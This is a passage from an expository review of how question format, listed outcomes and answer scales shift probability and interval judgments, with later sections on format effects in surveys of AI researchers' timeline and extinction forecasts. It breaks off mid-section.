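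Klayman and colleagues were concerned that some of the apparent overconfidence in earlier research was a statistical artifact. If a researcher sorts questions by how many people got them right, the "hard" group will include some on which people were unlucky, so confidence will exceed accuracy in that group even if nobody is biased. In three experiments, they used new methods to separate such effects from psychological ones and still found a real difference between confidence and accuracy.

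Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, studied how the widths of people's ranges contribute to overconfidence, using questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Widths that vary at random can reduce the hit rate even if they are right on average. Suppose a person's best guesses about populations miss by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 10 million. An accurate 80% range then extends 12.8 million on each side of the guess. If half the person's ranges are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide, the narrow ones contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average hit rate of about 71%. Soll and Klayman found that such variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be, which would give a hit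 rate of 39% in this example.

The same person would look less overconfident in the half-range format for purely arithmetical reasons. Someone whose ranges are 40% of the proper width acts as if the standard deviation were 4 million instead of 10 million. If asked whether the population is above a figure 4 million below their best guess, they will say yes with 84% confidence and be right 66% of the time. They are overconfident by less than 20 points, compared with 41 for the range. If the figure is 20 million below their best guess, they will be practically certain and right 98% of the time. A lower overconfidence score in the half-range format therefore does not by itself show that people express a different belief in that format. A cleaner test has to use the same events in both formats.

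### The same ranges, stated and judged

Hansson and colleagues ran such a test with 40 students in two groups of 20. Each student in the first group stated ranges for the populations of 120 countries, drawn at random from a list of 188. They were to be 50% sure of 40 ranges, 75% sure of another 40 and certain of the remaining 40. Each student in the second group then saw one first-group student's 120 ranges in random order and judged, from 0% to 100%, the probability that each contained the true population. The statements they judged did not mention how sure the first student was supposed to be.

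Both groups had the same ranges, so the hit rate was the same for both. The judges' probabilities were on average about 10 percentage points higher than the hit rate. The students who had stated the ranges were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). They gave wider ranges when the instructions required them to be more certain, but they did not widen them enough.

The judges then stated their own ranges for the same 120 countries and became about as overconfident as the first group, so having just considered a range for each country did not seem to help. All the judges did the two tasks in the same order, so fatigue may have affected this second comparison, though not the comparison between groups. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which judging the same ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence found in stating them.

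These results violate procedure invariance, because people attach a higher probability to a range when they have to construct it.

### What four remembered values can tell

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, explain the difference without assuming any bias in how people recall or process information. In their "naïve sampling model", people accurately report the few examples they remember, but treat these as if they were a perfect miniature of the whole population. Hansson and colleagues break the process into three steps:

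1. The person thinks of a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia. This defines a group of comparable countries.
2. The person recalls the populations of a few other countries in the group.
3. To judge a range, the person reports the share of recalled populations that lie inside it. To state a range, the person reports quantiles of the recalled populations.

Suppose someone recalls four populations and has to state a range that is certain to contain Burma's. The naïve answer is to use the lowest and highest of the four. But Burma is a fifth country from the same group, and if the person knows nothing else about it, each of the five is equally likely to have the smallest population. Burma therefore falls below the range with probability 1/5. It falls above the range with probability 1/5 for the same reason, and the hit rate is 3/5, or 60%. With n recalled values, the expected hit rate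 is

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

whatever the distribution of populations looks like. Three values give 50%, and Hansson and colleagues found the same in a simulation that drew countries from the same continent. Seven values give 75%. It takes 19 to reach 90%.

Ranges with lower stated confidence have the same problem. In the simulation, 50% ranges based on four values contained the true number only about 34% of the time. One reason is that a few values tend to be less spread out than the population. They lie closer to their own average than to the population average, so the variance of four values around their own average is typically only three quarters of the true variance. The other reason is that the average of four values usually differs from the population average, so the range is centered in the wrong place.

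A sample proportion is not biased in this way. If 30% of Asian countries have populations below some figure, each recalled country has a 30% chance of being one of them, so on average 30% of the recalled countries will be below the figure. Likewise, if someone judging a range recalls four countries at random, and the range contains 60% of all the countries, on average 60% of the four will fall inside it.

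However, the format matters only if the judge recalls different countries from the person who stated the range. If both recall the same four, all of them lie inside a range that runs from the lowest to the highest, and the judge will also say 100%. Hansson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they suggest that partial overlap explains why their judges were still overconfident by about 10 points. That size is plausible, because if one of the judge's four countries is also one of the four behind the range, the judge's average answer for a range with a 60% chance of being right is (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4, or 70%. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because a continent has a limited number of countries and some are much better known than others.

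Being right on average is also a weaker property than calibration. A person who judges from four recalled countries can answer only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. When 30% of countries are below the figure, about 24% of people will recall none of those and answer 0%. The overconfidence score compares averages, so answers that are too low cancel answers that are too high. Even if the model is correct, one person's judgment of a range may be badly wrong, although the average of many would be close.

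### Memory, experience and age

If the number of recalled values matters, the capacity of short-term memory should matter too. *Naïve Point Estimation* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) puts that capacity at about four items, give or take two. Long experience should therefore help little. Someone who kept a running average of the revenues of 1,000 companies would know the true average to within about 3% of the standard deviation. Someone who saw the same 1,000 revenues but recalled only four when asked would typically be off by half a standard deviation, no better than a person who had seen far fewer.

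Lindskog and colleagues tested this in four experiments on best guesses. Suppose most companies in a market have either low or high revenues, with few in between. Four values are too few to reveal the two clusters, and their average often falls in the gap. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes guess values from the middle, even if they know that such values are rare. Participants did so, and when asked about those values, they knew that these were the least likely. The researchers also found that people made inferences based on whether they recognized an item. The model had not predicted this, and the researchers had to add it to their computer models.

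Hansson's 2007 thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, reports that experience alone did not eliminate overconfidence in stated ranges, and that overconfidence increased with age for ranges but not for probability judgments. A general increase in confidence with age would not easily explain that difference. An earlier thesis, *Overconfidence and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Intervals*, confirmed another prediction, that ranges are off center by a constant fraction of their width. Both the spread of a small sample and the error in its average grow in proportion to the spread of the population, so their ratio should stay the same.

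The model's implications for experts are less clear. In 2003 Hansson and colleagues thought it fitted the observation that experts are often better calibrated, since experts presumably have larger samples. But if short-term memory sets the limit, knowing more shouldn't help much. Experts may also be better in one respect and not in another, for instance by giving ranges that are closer to the truth but still miss it too often. McKenzie and colleagues (2008), in another paper called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts with novices and concluded that whether to consult experts should depend on which aspects of performance one wants.

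The direct evidence on memory is mixed. Kaesler and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Hansson and others in which people learned data about fictitious companies and then stated 80% ranges. Those who could repeat longer strings of digits were less overconfident, as the model predicts. But the strongest predictor of overconfidence was the variety of the values a person had correctly learned. People with less varied values in long-term memory were almost twice as overconfident as the rest. What people have stored therefore seems to matter, as well as how much they can hold in mind at once.

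In their own study, which used general knowledge, Kaesler and colleagues found no significant relation between digit span and either the width of ranges or overconfidence. The trend for width seems to match the model's prediction, although they describe it as the opposite. They ranked the widest range 1, so the correlation of −0.27 between digit span and rank means that people with better memories tended to give wider ranges. With 49 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.01, which is compatible with a sizable effect or with none. The correlation between digit span and overconfidence was only −0.06.

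### Narrow ranges as helpful answers

Kaesler and colleagues compared the sampling model with a rival explanation by Yaniv and Foster, who argued in the 1990s that people trade accuracy for informativeness. Saying Burma has between 1 million and 1 billion people, for example, is safe but useless. Yaniv and Foster's participants generally preferred to receive a narrow range that missed the true number over a broad one that contained it. When participants stated 95% ranges, the ranges contained the true number far less than 95% of the time. When they learned how much wider their ranges would have to be, they said such answers would be useless to the receiver.

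The informativeness account would also explain the effect of format, because people have to balance being precise against being right when they state a range, but not when they judge one they are given. Hansson and colleagues' experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two theories. If the informativeness account is correct, though, people choose their range partly to be helpful, and may never have believed that it had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

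The evidence for this account is not strong either. Kaesler and colleagues note that attempts to change why the receiver wanted the range did not affect overconfidence. In their own study, people who dislike unresolved questions gave narrower ranges (a correlation of 0.40 with rank), but this trait did not significantly predict overconfidence once the researchers accounted for memory and general confidence.

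Better incentives might help to separate helpfulness from belief. A contributor to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of these experiments do not reward honest ranges, and suspects that suitable scoring rules may be hard to construct. However, a proper scoring rule exists for a range with a fixed probability. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. Raising the upper bound by one unit adds one unit to the penalty for width, but removes ten if the true number lies beyond the new bound. Raising the bound therefore reduces the expected penalty until the chance that the number lies above it falls to 10%. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound leaves a 10% chance that the number lies below it.

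### Where small samples fall short

In a final report to the research program's funder, Juslin considered it remarkable "how successful the model has been". Much of the support comes from Juslin and close collaborators, but others have adopted parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, propose a broader theory in which people draw a series of mental samples, each similar to the one before. *The samplr package*, which presents software for such theories, uses Juslin and colleagues' assumption that people draw a fixed number of samples before stating a range.

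Small samples alone probably cannot explain the lowest hit rates. If the possible values are evenly spread, the model's 80% ranges should have a hit rate of 48% when people recall four values and 27% when they recall two. Kaesler and colleagues' participants had a hit rate of about 30%, so they would have had to recall barely more than two values on average. On some questions about sport or business, they may have had nothing comparable to recall, and the model would not explain where those ranges came from.

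The direction of the errors is another problem. In the example with four values, the true number is equally likely to fall below or above the range, but in the 2024 study on guesstimation, most of the ranges that missed were too high. This may be because the scale had a lower limit but no upper one. People may also recall larger examples more easily, but that would distort judged probabilities as well as stated ranges. Shared errors like these are only part of the explanation. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) removed the bias that participants shared and still found that their estimates differed from one another far more than their stated certainty implied.

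In a separate article, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) confirmed the effect of format in two experiments and concluded that people sample from memory by default. They also found that, under certain predictable circumstances, people form a general idea of a distribution's shape from experience, which tells them more than a handful of examples would.

According to *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence, than when they gave a single 80% range. The two requests are equivalent if the 20% chance of a miss is split evenly between the two sides. In the simple model, searching memory separately for each bound does not explain the improvement. If people recall four values for each bound, the chance that a new value lies below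 the lowest of the first four is 1/5, and the chance that it lies above the highest of the other four is also 1/5, so the hit rate stays at about 60%. The model can account for the improvement only if people recall more values for each bound, or if a question about the upper bound brings larger values to mind.

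## Experiments on uncertain events: lists of outcomes and answer scales

Anyone who asks for the probability of an event has to choose which outcomes to list and what answer scale to offer. Both choices change the answer, even though they give the respondent no information about the event. In one experiment, the average answer changed from 44% to 12%.

### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) describes an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. College students who saw the whole tree estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch, and assigned 7.8 to "all other problems". Another group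 saw a tree that lacked three of the named branches. The first group had put 39 failures in those three, so "all other problems" should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. The second group assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share grew from 26 to 43.

Experienced mechanics did better than the students, but their estimate for other problems still rose only about half as much as it should have. The researchers could also raise a branch's share by presenting it as two branches. All these comparisons are between groups that saw different trees, so they show that the judgments were inconsistent, but not how often a battery is to blame.

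Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may forget causes that the tree does not show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, as with a corroded cable between the battery and the starter. Or they may assume that a credible tree would name every important cause. Forgetting was a general problem, and unclear categories made it worse when the tree's designer could not avoid them. The tree's credibility explained none of the effect.

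### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has an amount of support, s, which represents the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

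If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

so a general description never has more support than a list of its parts, and usually has less. Brenner and Koehler call the list an explicit disjunction and the general description an implicit one. Replacing the description with the list is called unpacking.

For example, suppose a bridge has closed because of corrosion, a flood or a ship collision, and the evidence for each is equally strong. Each cause has a support of 1 when the question names it. A vaguer phrase that covers two of them, such as "natural causes" or "something else", has a support of only 1.5.

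| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was it corrosion? | 1/(1 + 1.5) | 40% |
| Was it a flood? | 1/(1 + 1.5) | 40% |
| Was it natural causes? | 1.5/(1.5 + 1) | 60% |
| Was it corrosion or a flood? | 2/(2 + 1) | 67% |

The probabilities for corrosion and flood add up to 80%, although together they make up the "natural causes" that got 60%. This is called subadditivity: the parts get more probability than the whole. A collision would also get 40%, so the three causes add up to 120%. But "natural causes" and "collision" add up to 100%. The theory therefore predicts that people's judgments will look coherent if a researcher checks only an event and its opposite. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions.

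In one experiment, people judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. On average, they gave natural causes 58%. Others, who judged natural causes separately, gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Natural causes actually account for more than 90% of deaths, so unpacking the category brought the estimate closer to the truth. Unpacking can also make estimates less accurate. People already overestimated unnatural deaths, and listing accidents and homicides separately should increase that error.

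Tversky and Koehler wanted to rule out the possibility that people take a named cause as a hint that it matters. They asked participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to take the digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, and larger when the evidence fitted several of the possibilities, even though such evidence does little to distinguish between them.

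Unpacking can also lower probability judgments. Wisniewski and colleagues found no sign that it generally raised them, and judgments fell when a category was unpacked into unrepresentative examples. They attribute this to people interpreting a category through its typical members. A question about "pneumonia, diabetes or any other disease" might draw attention away from heart disease and cancer, which "disease" alone would bring to mind. These lower judgments contradict the inequality above, so support theory is better seen as describing a common tendency than a law.

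### Equal shares for every category

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest a different explanation for the fault-tree results: people start by giving every listed category the same probability, 1/n for n categories, and then adjust too little for what they know. The probability they state for an event then depends on how the possibilities are divided up, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. Fox and Clemen concluded that forgotten causes, ambiguous categories and the wish to give the expected answer could not fully explain the bias.

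*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model that mixes support for an event with a prior belief in equal chances. In a simple version, a person with credence p in an event that covers k of the n listed categories will state

w × k/n + (1 − w) × p

where w is the weight on equal shares. Take the engineer who is 20% sure that a bridge will close within ten years, and let w be 0.25. If the form lists only "closes" and "stays open", the engineer will state 27.5%. If it splits "stays open" into three categories by the amount of repair work, the figure for "closes" falls to about 21%. If it instead splits "closes" into four causes and leaves "stays open" whole, the four causes add up to 35%.

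The model also implies that subtracting one yes-or-no answer from another should reduce the bias, because equal shares add the same amount to every answer and the subtraction removes it. For example, someone who is 30% sure that tomorrow's high will be below 20 degrees and 70% sure that it will be below 25 would state 35% and 65%. The stated answers differ by 30 points, three quarters of the 40-point difference between the person's actual beliefs. Differences between other pairs of answers shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes are still right.

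A question can suggest a set of possible outcomes without listing them. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and the second suggests seven. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans, assigning the wording at random.

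| Question | Equal shares, by wording | Median answer, by wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest day is Sunday | 1/2 or 1/7 | 24% or 15% |
| Weather question covering five of seven days | 1/2 or 5/7 | 60% or 71% |
| One of ten candidates gets a job offer | 1/2 or 1/10 | 70% or 50% |
| One of 30 stocks rises the most | 1/2 or 1/30 | 10% or 5% |

The difference for the stocks could easily be due to chance, but the other three fit the theory. A sports question, also with 1/2 or 1/7, gave a smaller and less certain difference. The five-day question rules out the explanation that the second wording simply makes people answer lower. If nothing distinguishes the days, the sensible answers to the two weather questions are about 14% for Sunday and about 71% for the five days, and the wording that brings all seven days to mind gave medians very close to these.

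Effects were generally smaller than in the original studies, and the effect on choices did not appear. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered a safer option and a risky one that depended on an event, and 23% chose the risky option under the two-possibility wording, compared with 11% under the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The comparison is imperfect because Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not, but wording that changes the probabilities people state may not change what they choose.

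### The numbers printed on the scale

In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1995) changed only the answer options. They gave 191 people, most of them university students, descriptions of 32 invented psychiatric patients. The descriptions were built from eight facts, such as whether the patient had ever assaulted anyone. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to force treatment on a patient who refused to enter the hospital.

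About half the participants used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The rest used a scale with extra options at the low end, from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" to 5%, and nothing higher than "greater than 40%". The average probability was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the second scale lacked high options. But answers of 10% or less made up 10.8% of answers on the first scale and 67.7% on the second. The missing high options cannot explain that difference, because people using the first scale could also choose 0% or 10%.

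Participants seem to have treated the scale partly as a line to place patients on. Among those with consistent thresholds, the median probability at which they began to call a patient dangerous was 60% on the ordinary scale and 20% on the other, about 60% of the way along each scale. The order of the patients hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the average probabilities on the two scales. The yes-or-no judgments changed much less than the probabilities. Participants called 37.0% of cases dangerous with the ordinary scale and 30.5% with the other.

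A second study found the same pattern among forensic clinicians. The patients were invented, so there were no real outcomes to show which scale was better. The results suggest that a ranking of patients deserves more trust than the percentages attached to them, which is a problem for a law that refers to a "high probability" of injury.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, tested two remedies for the effect of the answer scale on clinicians' judgments. Some clinicians answered in frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", and some received instruction in making these judgments. Neither remedy eliminated the effect. Frequency answers were lower on average than probability answers, but clinicians who rated a patient at 10 out of 100 saw that patient as a greater risk than clinicians who wrote 10%.

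The format also mattered when clinicians received a probability instead of giving one. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the frightening images of violent patients that "20 out of 100" brings to mind. If they are right, using frequencies can lower the probability that clinicians give but make a stated probability more alarming to them.

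### Fifty-fifty, odds and words

Several surveys that asked people to estimate the chances of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, report two studies in which this "blip" disappeared when people got a scale with explicit options instead of a blank. They conclude that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea, rather than to give a probability. Dividing the probability equally between yes and no would not explain why a printed scale removes the blip, although it would also produce answers of 50%.

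A few such answers can distort an average badly. If 80 people put a risk at 10% and 20 people with no idea write 50, the average is 18%. Deleting every 50 would also remove the answers of people who meant it. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, therefore looked at ways to redistribute the excess. Comparing an open question with an explicit scale can show roughly how many 50s are excess, but not which ones, or what those people would have said if they had known more.

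People can also express a credence as odds or on a pie diagram. These formats and percentages differ most near 0% and 100%. An increase from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial in percentages, but in odds it is an increase from 99:1 to 999:1. In a pie diagram, a 1% chance is a slice 3.6 degrees wide, and a 0.1% chance is almost impossible to draw.

In 1966, Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards compared probabilities with odds, using problems that have a correct answer. In a typical problem, a bag is equally likely to contain 70% or 30% red chips. Someone draws a chip 12 times, returning it each time, and gets eight red ones. The odds in favor of the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%. People usually give a much lower probability. Phillips and Edwards found that answers in odds were closer to the correct values. But when people's percentages are too cautious,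 any format that encourages extreme answers will look like an improvement. The same format could make answers less accurate where people are overconfident. Survey researchers have also used odds to ask about human extinction, where there is no correct answer to check against.

Words are less precise than any of these. People disagree about what "unlikely" means, and they may read it differently depending on how serious the outcome is. Some organizations publish definitions. The UN climate panel, for example, defines "unlikely" as a chance of 0% to 33%. An experiment with 1,202 people tested a similar scheme. People understood the intended meanings better from numbers than from words, and adding the words to the numbers did not help further. Numbers also led to fewer fifty-fifty answers. The experiment measured agreement with a set of definitions, however, and did not test whether forecasters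 do better when they must use numbers.

### Natural frequencies in a medical test

Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening program have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of the women who don't. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Bayes' theorem gives

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents the same problem in counts. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 women without breast cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

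These counts are natural frequencies, which *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes as whole-number counts that preserve the structure of the sample, so the reader can see which groups are subsets of others. They also simplify the calculation. The numbers 80 and 950 already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader only has to add and divide. Rewriting 9.6% as "96 out of 1,000" would not simplify it in this way, because the reader would still have to account for the 1%.

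Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage demonstrated the benefit of frequencies in 1995. According to the review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), their participants solved 48% of problems correctly with frequencies and 22% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures were 38.8% and 19.7%. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, discussed in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), found 24% and 4%. Success rates varied widely, but they were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with frequencies each time. Unlike the judgments about psychiatric patients, these problems have a mathematically correct answer, so the gain is in accuracy.

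Even so, about three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis answered incorrectly with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many turned the counts back into probabilities and then made mistakes in the harder calculation. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, looked for typical errors in 1,773 answers to 19 problems. With natural frequencies, fewer people gave the base rate (1% in the mammogram problem) or the share of people who have both the disease and a positive result (0.8%). But the share who gave the hit rate (80%), which a patient would find the most alarming of the three wrong answers, was about the same in both formats, at roughly 10% to 12%.

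Natural-frequency experiments usually change the question along with the information. People read counts and then complete a phrase such as "___ out of ___", so either change could improve their answers. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe experiments that separate the two. When the information was in percentages of a group, people did equally well whether the question asked for the probability of a single event or for a proportion of the group. When the question asked for a probability, it made no difference whether the percentages described a group or a single case. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from how the counts organize the information. The question still has some influence, since *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* notes that people's answers depend on how well the question's wording matches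 the problem's.

The mammogram problem also gives people every number they need. An engineer judging an old bridge has no such counts, and writing "20 out of 100" instead of "20%" does not provide them. Studies in which people had to rely on their own judgment give better evidence on whether answering in frequencies helps, and their results are mixed. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity with frequencies, but the numbers printed on the scale still influenced the clinicians who answered in frequencies.

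## Surveys that randomize how a forecast is asked for

The form of a question also changes forecasts that governments and journalists might use. The best-documented case is a series of surveys in which AI researchers predicted when machines would outperform human workers. In the 2023 round, forecasts from researchers who were asked for a year put the date about half as far away as forecasts from those who were asked for a probability.

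### Naming a year or naming a probability

The central question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability group said how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the fixed-years group gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Curves fitted to the answers reached 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probability group and 34 years for the fixed-years group.

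*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers. These also differ by a factor of two, so the difference does not come from the curves.

| Chance that machines can do every task | Fixed-probability group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 5 years | within 10 years |
| 30% | not asked | within 20 years |
| 50% | within 20 years | within 40 years |
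| 90% | within 50 years | above the median answer for 40 years |

The gap is also large for individual occupations. The median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 20 years. About 85% of the fixed-probability group thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey, so the participants may not be typical of the field. But each participant got a randomly chosen format, and 95% of them finished, so a skewed sample is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups.

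### The effect since 2016

In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that format affected answers to all their prediction questions, as it had in earlier pilot studies. In a regression on the logarithm of the number of years until high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-probability format had a coefficient of −0.34 (p = 0.044), which means it made the expected wait about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71).

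Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a 2019 survey with a less demanding definition, which required machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The coefficient was −0.570, which makes the wait about 43% shorter than under the fixed-years format. The paper's text gives the reduction as 57%, but that is the share of the wait that remains. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. However, the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the 2019 result is unlikely to be due to chance.

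AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, ran another round in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods still described the 2024 results as "coming soon" after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025.

The effect of format is large compared with changes of opinion over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, while the two formats in 2023 gave dates 17 years apart. If the researchers had used only the fixed-years format in 2022 and only the fixed-probability format in 2023, they could have reported a large change of opinion even if opinions had not changed. They used both formats in both years, and the dates also became significantly earlier within the fixed-probability group alone (p = 0.0001).

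### Two possible causes

The fixed-probability group gave earlier dates than the other group for both the 10% and 50% probabilities, and a tendency to give overly narrow ranges does not explain this. Naming a year for a given probability means stating a quantile, and people who do this for other unknown quantities tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But narrowing a range around the right middle makes its 10% date later and leaves its 50% date unchanged.

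Some people may have misunderstood the fixed-years questions. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave incoherent answers, with probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, as if each answer covered a separate period. The researchers removed the incoherent answers, but they could not catch everyone who might have made this mistake. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance in the first ten years, another 15% in the next ten and another 25% in the twenty after that. The correct answers are 10%, 25% and 50%. If they misread the question, they will write 10%, 15% and 25%, which looks coherent but implies a much later date.

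This mistake can't explain the whole gap, because it doesn't affect the answer for the first ten years. The fixed-years group gave a median of 10% for that period. A straight line between the other group's medians (10% after five years and 50% after 20) gives about 23% after ten.

### How the researchers combined the formats

The published date of 2047 comes from both groups. The calculation has three steps:

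1. Fit a curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. It gives a probability for every future year.
2. Average everyone's probabilities for each year, giving the two formats equal weight.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The result was 24 years after the survey. The fixed-probability answers alone would have given 17 years, or about 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone would have given 34 years, or about 2057. The result need not be exactly halfway between the two because the researchers averaged probabilities, not dates.

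Adamczewski also checked whether other choices in the calculation mattered. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. One person gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distributions with curves that matched every answer hardly changed the combined forecast. Using the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean changed it more, making the forecast reach low probabilities later and high ones earlier. These checks don't show which question format deserves more weight.

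The fitted curves also assume that the event will happen eventually. For people who answered "never" or "infinity", the researchers entered 100 million years.

### All tasks or all occupations

Other participants answered a question that seems almost the same, about when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

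Wording can't account for all of this, because the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further off, much as naming a cause of car trouble makes it seem more likely. After testing the questions in interviews, the researchers also suspected that some people thought occupations included physical work but tasks did not. Others may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible.

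Random assignment shows that the set of questions as a whole affected the answers, but not which part of it did. To find out, a survey would have to vary one part at a time, for example by asking about all occupations without first asking about particular jobs.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. A single date prevents people from picking whichever of the two they prefer. Of seven papers that cited the 2023 survey and gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the earlier one. But if some participants thought the questions were about different events, the pooled date does not describe either event.

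### Wordings of the extinction question

The 2023 survey also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant got one of three wordings at random.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
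| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it should not get a higher probability than all the ways together. The difference between the means is small but would be unlikely to arise by chance in samples of this size, and it went in the same direction in 2022. The more specific wording may bring a particular story to mind, as support theory would predict.

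AI Impacts takes the similar medians as evidence that the result does not depend much on the wording. That is reasonable for the wordings tested, but all three questions asked for a percentage.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

A much larger difference appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament in 2022, asking specialists and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

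The public survey had 912 participants, all college graduates. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". They also saw ten examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

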